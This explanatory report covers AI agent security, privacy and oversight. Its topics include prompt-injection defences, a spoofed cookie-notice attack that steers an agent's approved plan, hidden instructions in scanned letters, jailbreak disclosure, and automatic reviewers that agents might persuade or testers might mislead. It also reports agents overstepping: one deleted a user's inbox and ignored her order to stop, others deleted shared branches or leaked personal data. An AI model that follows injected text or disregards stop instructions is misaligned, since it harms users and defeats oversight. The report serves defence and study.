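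Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons unfairly favor unprotected agents because many companies already make a person approve every important action. It would be fairer to compare how much agents can do without human approval.

PRUDENTIA, a new system, gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action. Labels therefore save work for a company that would otherwise review every payment. But when PRUDENTIA does ask for approval, its security depends on the person refusing malicious requests.

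*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans must cover many possibilities in advance. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test with real desktop software, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

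Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that works without adding any instructions. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and land on a malicious site. Every step is in the approved plan, but the attacker chooses which branch the agent takes. A security policy can classify "send an email" as risky, but it can't classify "click here" in the same way because that action has no fixed meaning.

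Labels can also get lost over time. For example, an agent might read a malicious ticket on Monday, save its own summary to memory and act on that summary on Friday. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a system that tracks the influence of such content through changes of wording, decisions and stored memories. In 400 test scenarios, the system detected it substantially better than FIDES. But the system analyses records afterwards, so it is more useful for investigating attacks than for preventing them.

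Even perfect labels don't stop every leak. If an agent books a meeting room only when a confidential file says that a merger has been approved, anyone who sees the booking learns about the merger. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of inference. Blocking it completely would mean forbidding nearly all visible actions after the agent has read a secret.

### When ordinary permissions are enough

Least privilege looks attractive. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent, a least-privilege defense, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in Progent's own evaluation, while ordinary task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

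Most of the remaining attacks exploit actions the rules allow, and an attacker who finds such a gap in the rules can use it every time. In tests reported in *NOMOS* (2026), attackers diverted payments to recipients the user already knew. One agent also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address from the user's request, which the written policy didn't forbid. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model on 609 task-attack pairs. Eighteen attacks got past the permissions, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of actions.

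Tighter rules also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of approved recipients stopped a payment to a new recipient and reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The models resisted every attack in that test even without the list.

The principle of separating instructions from data still applies to AI models, but developers can't rely on the model to enforce it. Ordinary permissions may be enough for an assistant that only sorts internal files. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can also send confidential files needs data labels much more, even if using them means leaving some work to people.

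### Access control after training

In an ordinary file system, software checks a person's permission each time she opens a file, so a nurse who changes departments can lose access the same day.

If a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on all its internal documents, including staff disciplinary records, the files keep their permissions, but the weights have no separate permissions for what the model learned from each file. Anyone who can question the assistant might get it to repeat something from the disciplinary records. That includes people who have lost permission to read those files, because revoking permission doesn't change the weights.

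The reader labels in FIDES suggest a cautious rule. If the hospital treats the model as text derived from its training documents, only people who may read all of those documents may use it. Say three documents have these permitted readers:

- Ana, Ben and Cleo
- Ben, Cleo and Dev
- Cleo and Dev

Only Cleo could use the model, and with thousands of documents, perhaps nobody could. The rule is stricter than necessary for documents the model has barely memorized, but the hospital can't easily tell which ones those are. Differential privacy could limit what the model reveals about a single record, but it gives much weaker protection to a secret that appears in many documents.

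It is usually better to keep restricted documents out of training and let the assistant fetch them when someone asks a question, using that person's permissions. The old permission check then works again, and the hospital can withdraw access immediately.

The assistant can still share a fetched document with the wrong person, which is the situation reader labels were designed for. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this kind of leak is now a more urgent privacy problem than models repeating their training data.

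The system also needs to verify who sent each request. In five of the nine scenarios that *aiAuthZ* compared, someone impersonated the agent's owner. Rules about tool inputs couldn't distinguish these requests from real ones, but checking the sender's identity for each message blocked all five. Access control therefore doesn't need a new definition, but the hospital has to apply it before training because it can't attach separate permissions to the weights afterwards.

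### Patching a tendency

A conventional vulnerability is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Once a programmer corrects those lines, the attack fails on every updated copy.

Bieringer and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for models. Almost all models are vulnerable to the same broad kinds of attack, and there can be dozens or hundreds of ways to construct a malicious input. Often nobody can tell whether a weakness came from the training data, reused weights or something else. Rescorla mentions that models that refuse a harmful request in prose may comply when it is written as a poem, so training against one wording doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

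Retraining can also cause new problems. Rescorla gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after attempts to make it less "woke".

A model's vulnerability is better described as the rate at which it fails on a given kind of input in a given use, and a patch as a measured reduction in that rate. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 known jailbreaks and their success rate falls from 40% to 1%. If new jailbreaks of the same kind still work 25% of the time, the developer has mostly taught the model to recognise the old ones. The developer also needs to check whether the model now refuses harmless questions or behaves worse in other ways.

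The same mistake can have very different consequences depending on how an AI model is used. Bieringer and colleagues note that confusing red with green is much more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. They propose that reports focus on the weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since lists of possible weaknesses already exist.

A failure rate is only useful if testers count the right failures. *How (not) to hack AI?* criticises jailbreak research for mostly ignoring attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. It also says many safety benchmarks don't match current safety policies. If developers allow a model to answer a question it used to refuse, an old benchmark can count the answer as a successful attack.

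Patching has to be redefined for AI models, because a flaw may have no faulty line of code to correct and may never be completely removed. The traditional meaning still applies to the surrounding software. For example, engineers can patch a system by taking away an agent's permission to delete database tables, and they can verify that the fix works.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and closed weights

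In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole its design. Only the key, which the army can change, should need to be secret. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies this history to AI and corrects a common misunderstanding. Hiding a design can slow attackers down, but depending on it is a mistake, particularly because secrecy also keeps out people who might find and report flaws.

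The developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret. Whether this violates the principle depends on what the secrecy is meant to protect.

If a company claims that nobody can manipulate its model because the weights are secret, it is relying on obscurity. Attackers can often develop adversarial examples on a similar model and use them against the secret one. Hiding safety rules in the system prompt also relies on obscurity, and users have repeatedly extracted system prompts from models. Rescorla cites advice from the security organisation OWASP not to treat system prompts as secret.

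Kerckhoffs's principle says a cipher should stay secure even when its design is public, but it doesn't call for publishing the messages the cipher protects. Like the messages, a model's weights need protecting, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing, with little loss of ability. A company can't take back weights once it has published them.

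Weights would also make a poor key, because replacing them can mean another training run costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and competitors can partly copy a model by collecting its answers. A misuse monitor fits Kerckhoffs's principle more easily. The provider can publish how the monitor works and keep the current alert thresholds secret, because it can change them quickly if they leak.

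Publishing a model's weights lets more people look for flaws, as supporters of open weights argue, but this helps less than publishing source code does for software. Outsiders can test an open model as much as they like and examine its internal mechanisms, but they can't read its weights as they would source code, and some backdoors may be undetectable even with full access. The weights also don't reveal how the developer trained the model.

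Kerckhoffs's principle still holds for safeguards, which should work even if attackers know the design and have stolen the weights. The principle doesn't settle whether a developer should publish the weights, which depends on how much outside testing would improve the model and how much harm people could do with an unrestricted copy.

### Disclosing a flaw that nobody can fix

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the company privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the flaw. This process, called coordinated disclosure, protects users during the delay, and publication lets other developers learn from the mistake.

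Bieringer and colleagues argue that this disclosure process breaks down for AI. The company may have no fix when the deadline arrives. Responsibility may be split between the original developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and whoever supplied the data. Other developers may not be able to reproduce the problem without access to the secret model. There may also be far too many malicious inputs for engineers, lawyers and press officers to deal with each one.

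Existing systems for reporting AI incidents are inadequate. Bieringer and colleagues reviewed nine databases of AI incidents and found that only three accepted direct submissions. A widely used reporting format from the OECD has 29 fields for describing an incident, but none covers the attacker.

They propose several changes:

- Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, called disclosure datasets, so that developers can use them to prepare their next models.
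- If a model is secret, the reporter would identify the cause and demonstrate the same problem on a public model.
- Reports would give the exact version of the model, so that companies using it can tell whether they are affected.
- An independent organisation would oversee the process and advise those affected.

Reporting jailbreaks in batches makes sense because there are many of them and fixing them often requires retraining. But a batch is also a collection of working attacks, including some on open models that can't be withdrawn. A developer might also train against the listed examples and leave the underlying weakness in place, as with the 500 jailbreaks. Demonstrating a flaw on a public model could lead other developers to fix the wrong thing if the reporter has misidentified the cause.

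It would help to separate flaws in the system from tendencies in the model. Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden sentence makes an email assistant forward attachments to strangers. The company running the assistant can restrict forwarding within days, so the usual disclosure deadline makes sense for that flaw. The model's tendency to obey hidden sentences may last for years and affect many other products, so she might never publish if she waited for a complete fix.

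She could instead publish a general description once the company has restricted forwarding, and give the exact sentences only to developers who need them for testing. Conventional bugs in AI software can still go through the existing process, as a 2023 flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow did. The duty to warn the people who can reduce the harm remains, but publication can't always wait for a complete fix.

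## How do the requirements change when people use and supervise the system?

Many defences leave the final decision to a person, as PRUDENTIA does when it asks for approval. People also have to decide what an assistant may tell others about them, and whether to believe its account of what it did.

### What an approval is supposed to mean

Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, many products show a permission prompt, a short message with buttons to allow or refuse the action. The design assumes that someone who clicks "allow" has read the message, knows what the action will do and wants it done.

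Even a careful reader often can't know what the action will do. If an agent asks to run a script called cleanup.py, the prompt shows the script's name but not the line inside it that deletes the customer table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

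Phone users had the same trouble long before agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Only 3% of survey respondents could correctly answer all the questions about what the permissions meant.

### How often people say yes

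Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97 of 100 commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, though they may also disagree with plans more often.

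Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automatic reviewer, a language model that approves or blocks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts break down as follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
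|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the reviewer's 937, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

The results come from Anthropic, which sells the reviewer and doesn't say how many harmless commands it would have blocked in those sessions. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and may have clicked faster than they would at work. But they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't explain that decline, although the testers who saw the most prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

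Programmers' own accounts support this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People rarely understate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

### Why attention fades

People respond less to something that keeps recurring, an effect called habituation. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked this with brain scans and eye tracking over a working week, then followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. After three weeks, nearly 80% of people who saw warnings that changed in appearance still behaved safely, compared with 55% of those who saw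 the same design each time.

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research in which the response to a warning had already weakened by the second showing. However, *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 replication of a different habituation experiment. The replication apparently couldn't reproduce the original data, though it also changed the incentives and the analysis.

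Something similar may be happening among people who review code written by agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers over seven months. The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

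### Alternatives to asking every time

Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely, and having it ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic says this cut prompts by 84% in its own use. The files inside the sandbox still need protection, because the agent can damage them without asking.

A system can also ask people to approve only risky actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense for protecting files but makes less sense for protecting privacy, because an agent has to read a secret before it can reveal it.

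Users can also set the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

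The people who wrote their own rules blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action and 54% for those helped by the model. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. That rate is partly a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" no longer saw the prompt. But the rule-writers also blocked less overall, and they felt no less in control than the others. The gap between them and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group.

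An automatic reviewer makes most of these decisions in place of the user. Anthropic's version first applies a quick filter designed to err towards blocking, then reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

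*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent. In its example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. An automatic reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and blocks seven. The agent finds a safer route in four of those seven cases, so the user has to make three decisions instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping, but testers also found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

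For routine programming, the evidence favours a sandbox plus an automatic reviewer over repeatedly prompting a person for approval. The evidence is much weaker for rare actions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its experiment tested people clicking through prompts in a session rather than an engineer making one important decision.

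### An appointment and an employer

A permission prompt usually lets the user decide whether an agent may read a file or send a message. That choice is too coarse to protect privacy, because the same fact can be fine to tell one person and harmful to tell another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her 2004 theory of contextual integrity around this point. In her theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of a social setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the rule under which it passes (the "transmission principle").

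Suppose Maya has had headaches and blurred vision for two weeks, and asks her assistant to book a clinic appointment and tell her manager that she will be away. Two messages would be appropriate:

| | To the clinic | To her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya's assistant | Maya's assistant |
| Recipient | The booking desk | Her manager |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Type of information | Her symptoms and how long she has had them | That she is away on Tuesday from 10 to 12 |
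| Rule | In confidence, to arrange her care | Only what the manager needs to plan the work |

If the assistant includes Maya's symptoms in the message to her manager, it violates the norm, even though it had permission to read them and to write to the manager. It can also violate the norm by adding "Neurology" to a calendar that her colleagues can see. The norm also limits what the assistant can tell the clinic, which doesn't need to know that Maya is free on Thursday because of a job interview.

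The norm for sharing a symptom also depends on who receives it and why. If Maya later asks for a different screen at work, she may want the company's doctor to know about her vision. Information-flow labels can keep her symptoms from her manager, but only after somebody has decided that he shouldn't have them.

### Do models respect these norms?

PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, found that models answered questions about privacy norms much better than they followed those norms as agents. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%.

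Newer models do better on a single task, but their failures add up over repeated use. In CIMemories, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, models wrote messages with access to stored facts about invented users. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the protected facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. *AgentCIScope* (2026) similarly found that repeating each task five times raised agents' leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. In one of its examples, someone in human resources asks GPT-6 Astra to send a candidate an update, and the model discloses more than it should.

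*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that an agent becomes more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. For example, if Maya's assistant arranges a meeting with three colleagues' assistants and each of them explains its user's absences, Maya's assistant may start explaining hers too.

Agents that protect privacy better often do worse at their tasks. *PrivacyFlow* cites work in which agents that completed their tasks better also tended to commit more violations, and in CIMemories, models with fewer violations often left out facts that the recipient needed. An assistant that told the clinic nothing would score perfectly on privacy but get Maya the wrong appointment. A test therefore has to count what an agent wrongly withholds as well as what it wrongly reveals. Some tests don't count both. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the benchmark AgentDAM, for example, counts any use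 of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it.

One design reduces the conflict by splitting the work between two models. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent in which one model selects the facts a task requires, and a second model, which receives only those facts, communicates with outsiders. The second model can't reveal Maya's job interview to the clinic because it never receives that information. But if the clinic asks an unexpected question, such as whether she takes any medication, the assistant has to consult the first model or Maya.

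### Whose instructions count?

An assistant like Maya's may act for her under a company's rules while reading text from strangers. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company that built the product, then the user's. By default, it gives no authority to text in emails, web pages and tool results.

The assistant can still use facts from strangers' text. If the clinic writes that it has moved the appointment to 10:30, the assistant should update the calendar, because Maya asked it to arrange the visit. If the clinic asks for five years of medical records, the assistant should check with her first. Her request to book a visit doesn't cover sharing them, even though the clinic is honest.

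A ranking is less helpful when the company and the user want opposite things. Suppose Maya's employer provides the assistant and instructs it to record the reason for every absence. A strict ranking would favour the employer. Owning the tool gives the employer a say over which calendar the assistant uses, but it doesn't give the employer a right to know Maya's symptoms. The assistant could decline to record the reason and tell Maya about the instruction, so she can book by phone if she prefers.

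Even when an agent deals with only one user and no strangers, it can be hard to tell what she has authorised. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project, and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where an automatic reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent.

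Delegation between agents makes this worse because the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so anything the first agent added looks authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user said. It checks again when the results come back, in case the second agent was hijacked by something it read.

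### Do explanations make people better supervisors?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of practitioners said they check an agent's reasoning or logs. Even a faithful explanation helps a supervisor only if it makes her better at telling wrong actions from right ones.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but explaining its answers didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

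The effect is easy to miss in a test that reports only average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so she gets 72 + 8 = 80 correct. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so she gets 76 + 5 = 81 correct. Her accuracy rises slightly, but she now catches five of the AI's 20 errors instead of eight.

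Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI system if checking them is easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance when people had to solve difficult mazes and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. Making people think before they see the system's answer can also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that this reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least.

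Persuasive explanations may mislead machines as well. Anthropic hides the agent's comments from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic showed the reviewer both those comments and the tools' results, the reviewer did worse at catching cases where the agent overstepped. The equivalent for human supervisors would be to show them what an action will change before showing them the agent's reasons for it.

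### When does human oversight protect a system?

The argument for human oversight is that an agent will sometimes choose a harmful action, through error or because an attacker has steered it, and a person who reviews the action can recognise and stop it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for this to work: the person has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise the risk, is in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance), and is motivated to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that intervention has to be feasible at that moment.

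A supervisor needs time, information, skill and the power to stop the system. If she had each of these in 90% of cases, independently of the others, she would have all four in only 66% of cases. An attacker can also target the remaining 34%.

The first limit on supervision is the supervisor's time. Reading 200 approval prompts a day at 20 seconds each takes more than an hour, and a supervisor without that hour will start approving by default. An attacker then only has to get the harmful request in late in a long session. But people can approve fewer steps without supervising less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

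People who approve a harmless-looking command without knowing what it does also approve whatever the agent hid behind it. Clearer prompts solve only part of this problem. All the prompts in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and people still approved between 40% and 67% of the excessive actions they saw. People also need the skill to judge the action. A clerk who can't judge a database command can only trust the agent or refuse everything and do the work herself.

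A supervisor needs to be able to stop an agent as well as watch it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Because a model may ignore typed instructions, the stop control has to be in software outside the model, which could, for example, cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

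When one of these conditions is missing, the approval is still recorded under somebody's name. The company may then blame an employee for a deletion she had no real chance of preventing, and see no need to fix the system. It would do better to hold deletions for a day so that people have time to notice a mistake. A disclosure can't be undone once Maya's manager has read about her symptoms, so a check before sending matters more for disclosures.

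That check affects privacy too, because the supervisor also receives the information. If the employer has a colleague approve the assistant's messages, the colleague learns about Maya's headaches from the message to the clinic. Maya could approve the message herself without revealing anything new. Providers face the same problem when they monitor customers' conversations for misuse.

A company can measure whether its supervisors notice harmful requests by copying Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous request, make sure approving it runs nothing, and count how many people refuse. If staff refuse only one fake request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company shouldn't rely on their approval to stop a real one. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

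## How can a builder decide when requirements conflict?

A supervisor can refuse a single bad message, but someone has to decide beforehand how much the system records, how quickly it changes and when it shuts down. In each of these decisions, a measure that improves security, safety or privacy can weaken one of the others.

Suppose a hospital builds an agent that drafts letters to family doctors when patients go home. The agent reads the patient's record, along with letters and scans from other clinics, and summarises the diagnosis, the current medicines and anything the family doctor needs to do. A hospital doctor corrects and approves the draft, and ordinary software sends it. The hospital sends 400 of these letters a day. (All the hospital's figures are illustrative.)

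### What the official texts require

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* treats validity and reliability as the base for the other requirements but doesn't rank the rest. According to the framework, builders will usually face trade-offs, for example between interpretability and privacy, and measuring a trade-off doesn't show how to resolve it. That choice depends on the values at stake, and the builder should be able to justify it openly. NIST is revising the framework, according to its web page, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for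 a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is no more specific about conflicts. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The builder must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to cope with faults. The article gives no rule for cases where a stronger defence makes the system less accurate.

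These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the core requirements stayed the same. An agent that only summarises records may not be high-risk, but one that recommends a change of treatment could count as a medical device.

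The first harmonised standard for the Act appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers the builder's quality management system, and that builders who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's rules on that subject. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 15, so the hospital still has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level is.

Data protection law applies to the agent whatever its risk category. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. It doesn't set a limit in days. It also requires appropriate security and sets stricter conditions for health data. Arthur Cox reports that EU governments have agreed a position on simplifying the data protection rules, but the changes are still only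 a proposal.

### What machine learning can't yet supply

Safety engineers often work to much stricter limits. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common target for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. The 97% includes every picture for which the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses, even if it wasn't the first.

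The committee behind the report concluded that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone, so engineers have to add other safeguards. If six stages in a row each missed 3% of errors and failed independently, only about 0.7 errors in a billion would get through all of them. But copies of a model rarely fail independently.

The committee also lists abilities that a learned component needs before engineers can use it in a safety-critical system. It should report how uncertain it is about each case, recognise inputs unlike anything in its training, and stay accurate under a known range of disturbances. Engineers should also be able to trace an error back to its cause, which is hard with large language models because of their size and the amount of data they are trained on. Formal proofs don't scale to these models, and the National Academies add that researchers still poorly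 understand the trade-offs among qualities such as robustness and security.

The report describes the field at the end of 2024 and concentrates on machines that can physically hurt people, so it doesn't assess today's models or letter-writing. But it does suggest that the hospital should look for assurance in the doctor's check, fixed rules and backups, because the agent will sometimes be wrong and they have to make up for it.

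### Analysing accidents and attacks together

If a hospital's safety team lists accidents, its security team lists attacks and its privacy officer lists legal duties, each might choose a measure that undermines another's work. A joint analysis avoids this by starting from the harm.

One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Engineers take each action a system can perform and ask how it could do harm. The action might not happen, might happen when it shouldn't, might come at the wrong time, or might stop too soon or go on too long. In 2013 William Young and Leveson extended the method to security by asking how an attacker could bring about the same events. If the hospital adds privacy to the list of harms, its analysis of the action "send a letter" might look like this:

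| Harm | Possible accident | Possible attack | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter gives the wrong dose | The agent copies an old prescription | A scan from another clinic contains hidden instructions | Software copies doses from the prescribing system, and a doctor checks them |
| The letter reaches the wrong person | The agent copies an address from an old letter | Hidden text supplies a new address | Software takes addresses only from the hospital's directory |
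| The letter reveals too much | The agent mentions an old psychiatric diagnosis in a letter about a broken wrist | An employee requests a letter about a neighbour | The agent sees only what the letter needs, and only for the requesting doctor's own patients |
| The letter arrives too late | The server fails | Criminals encrypt the hospital's files for ransom | Staff can write urgent letters without the agent |

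The address rule guards against both the accident and the attack, and it also protects privacy. But it makes the directory more valuable to an attacker, so the hospital has to restrict who can edit it.

Limiting what the agent sees is harder. Hiding psychiatric notes protects the privacy of the patient with the broken wrist, but a psychiatric drug can interact with a painkiller, so the agent needs the full list of medicines even if it doesn't need the diagnosis behind each one.

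Published lists can help a team find attacks it has overlooked. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 19 objectives that attackers might have, 40 techniques for achieving them and 25 categories of harmful content. The list of objectives covers only attackers, so the hospital still has to work out how the agent could get a dose wrong without being attacked.

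### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the wrong-recipient row, it might go like this:

1. **Claim:** Fewer than one letter in 100,000 goes to somebody who shouldn't receive it.
2. **Argument:** The software takes every address from the directory, the agent has no other way to send anything, and the directory is accurate.
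3. **Evidence:** Reviewers have read the sending code, testers have tried to send letters elsewhere, and staff regularly compare a sample of directory entries with what patients say.
4. **Open doubts:** A doctor might open the wrong patient's record, or someone might tamper with the directory.

Testing the finished agent couldn't support this claim by itself. Even after 3,000 test letters without a mistake, the error rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 146 letters a year. The hospital would need about 300,000 test letters without a mistake, which is 750 days of normal work. With the fixed rule, reviewers can check a small piece of ordinary code instead.

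Writing out the argument also shows which part is weakest. If staff find that one directory entry in 2,000 is out of date, the claim is probably false no matter how well the agent works. The hospital then has to improve the directory or make a weaker claim.

An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that many people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The hospital should therefore ask somebody outside the project to look for reasons the claim might be false.

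### Full logs or minimal storage?

An investigator wants to see everything the agent read and wrote, while the GDPR requires the hospital to delete what it no longer needs. If the agent counts as high-risk, the AI Act will also require automatic logs of events. The hospital will have to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

The hospital can meet both demands because it doesn't need a second copy of every record. For each letter, it can log the records the agent read and their versions, the model version, the settings and random seed, the tool calls and the name of the approving doctor. It keeps this short log for six months and the full text, including drafts, for only 30 days, unless somebody reports a problem. The full-text store then holds about 12,000 cases at a time instead of about 73,000. If an outside company runs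 the model, its retention policy must fit these limits.

To investigate an older case, staff fetch the same record versions and run the agent again. They can check that they have rebuilt the input exactly by comparing its hash with the hash of the original. The hospital should compute the hash with a secret key, because otherwise someone who knew most of a patient's record could guess the rest and test the guess against the hash.

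Past complaints would show whether 30 days is long enough. If a fifth of serious errors are discovered after that, the hospital has a case for keeping the text longer. It should also try to reconstruct 50 old cases from the short log alone to check whether that log is sufficient.

Some risk remains either way. If a rerun fails after 30 days, nobody can recover the original drafts. A thief could still take 12,000 cases, and even the short log reveals who was a patient and when.

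### Fast updates or repeated validation?

Suppose a researcher reports that hidden text in scanned letters can make the agent reveal details it should leave out. The developers have a retrained model that resists the trick, but fully testing it takes two weeks. The National Academies warn that small changes to a model or its settings can have very large effects on the system, so a quick look at the new model isn't enough.

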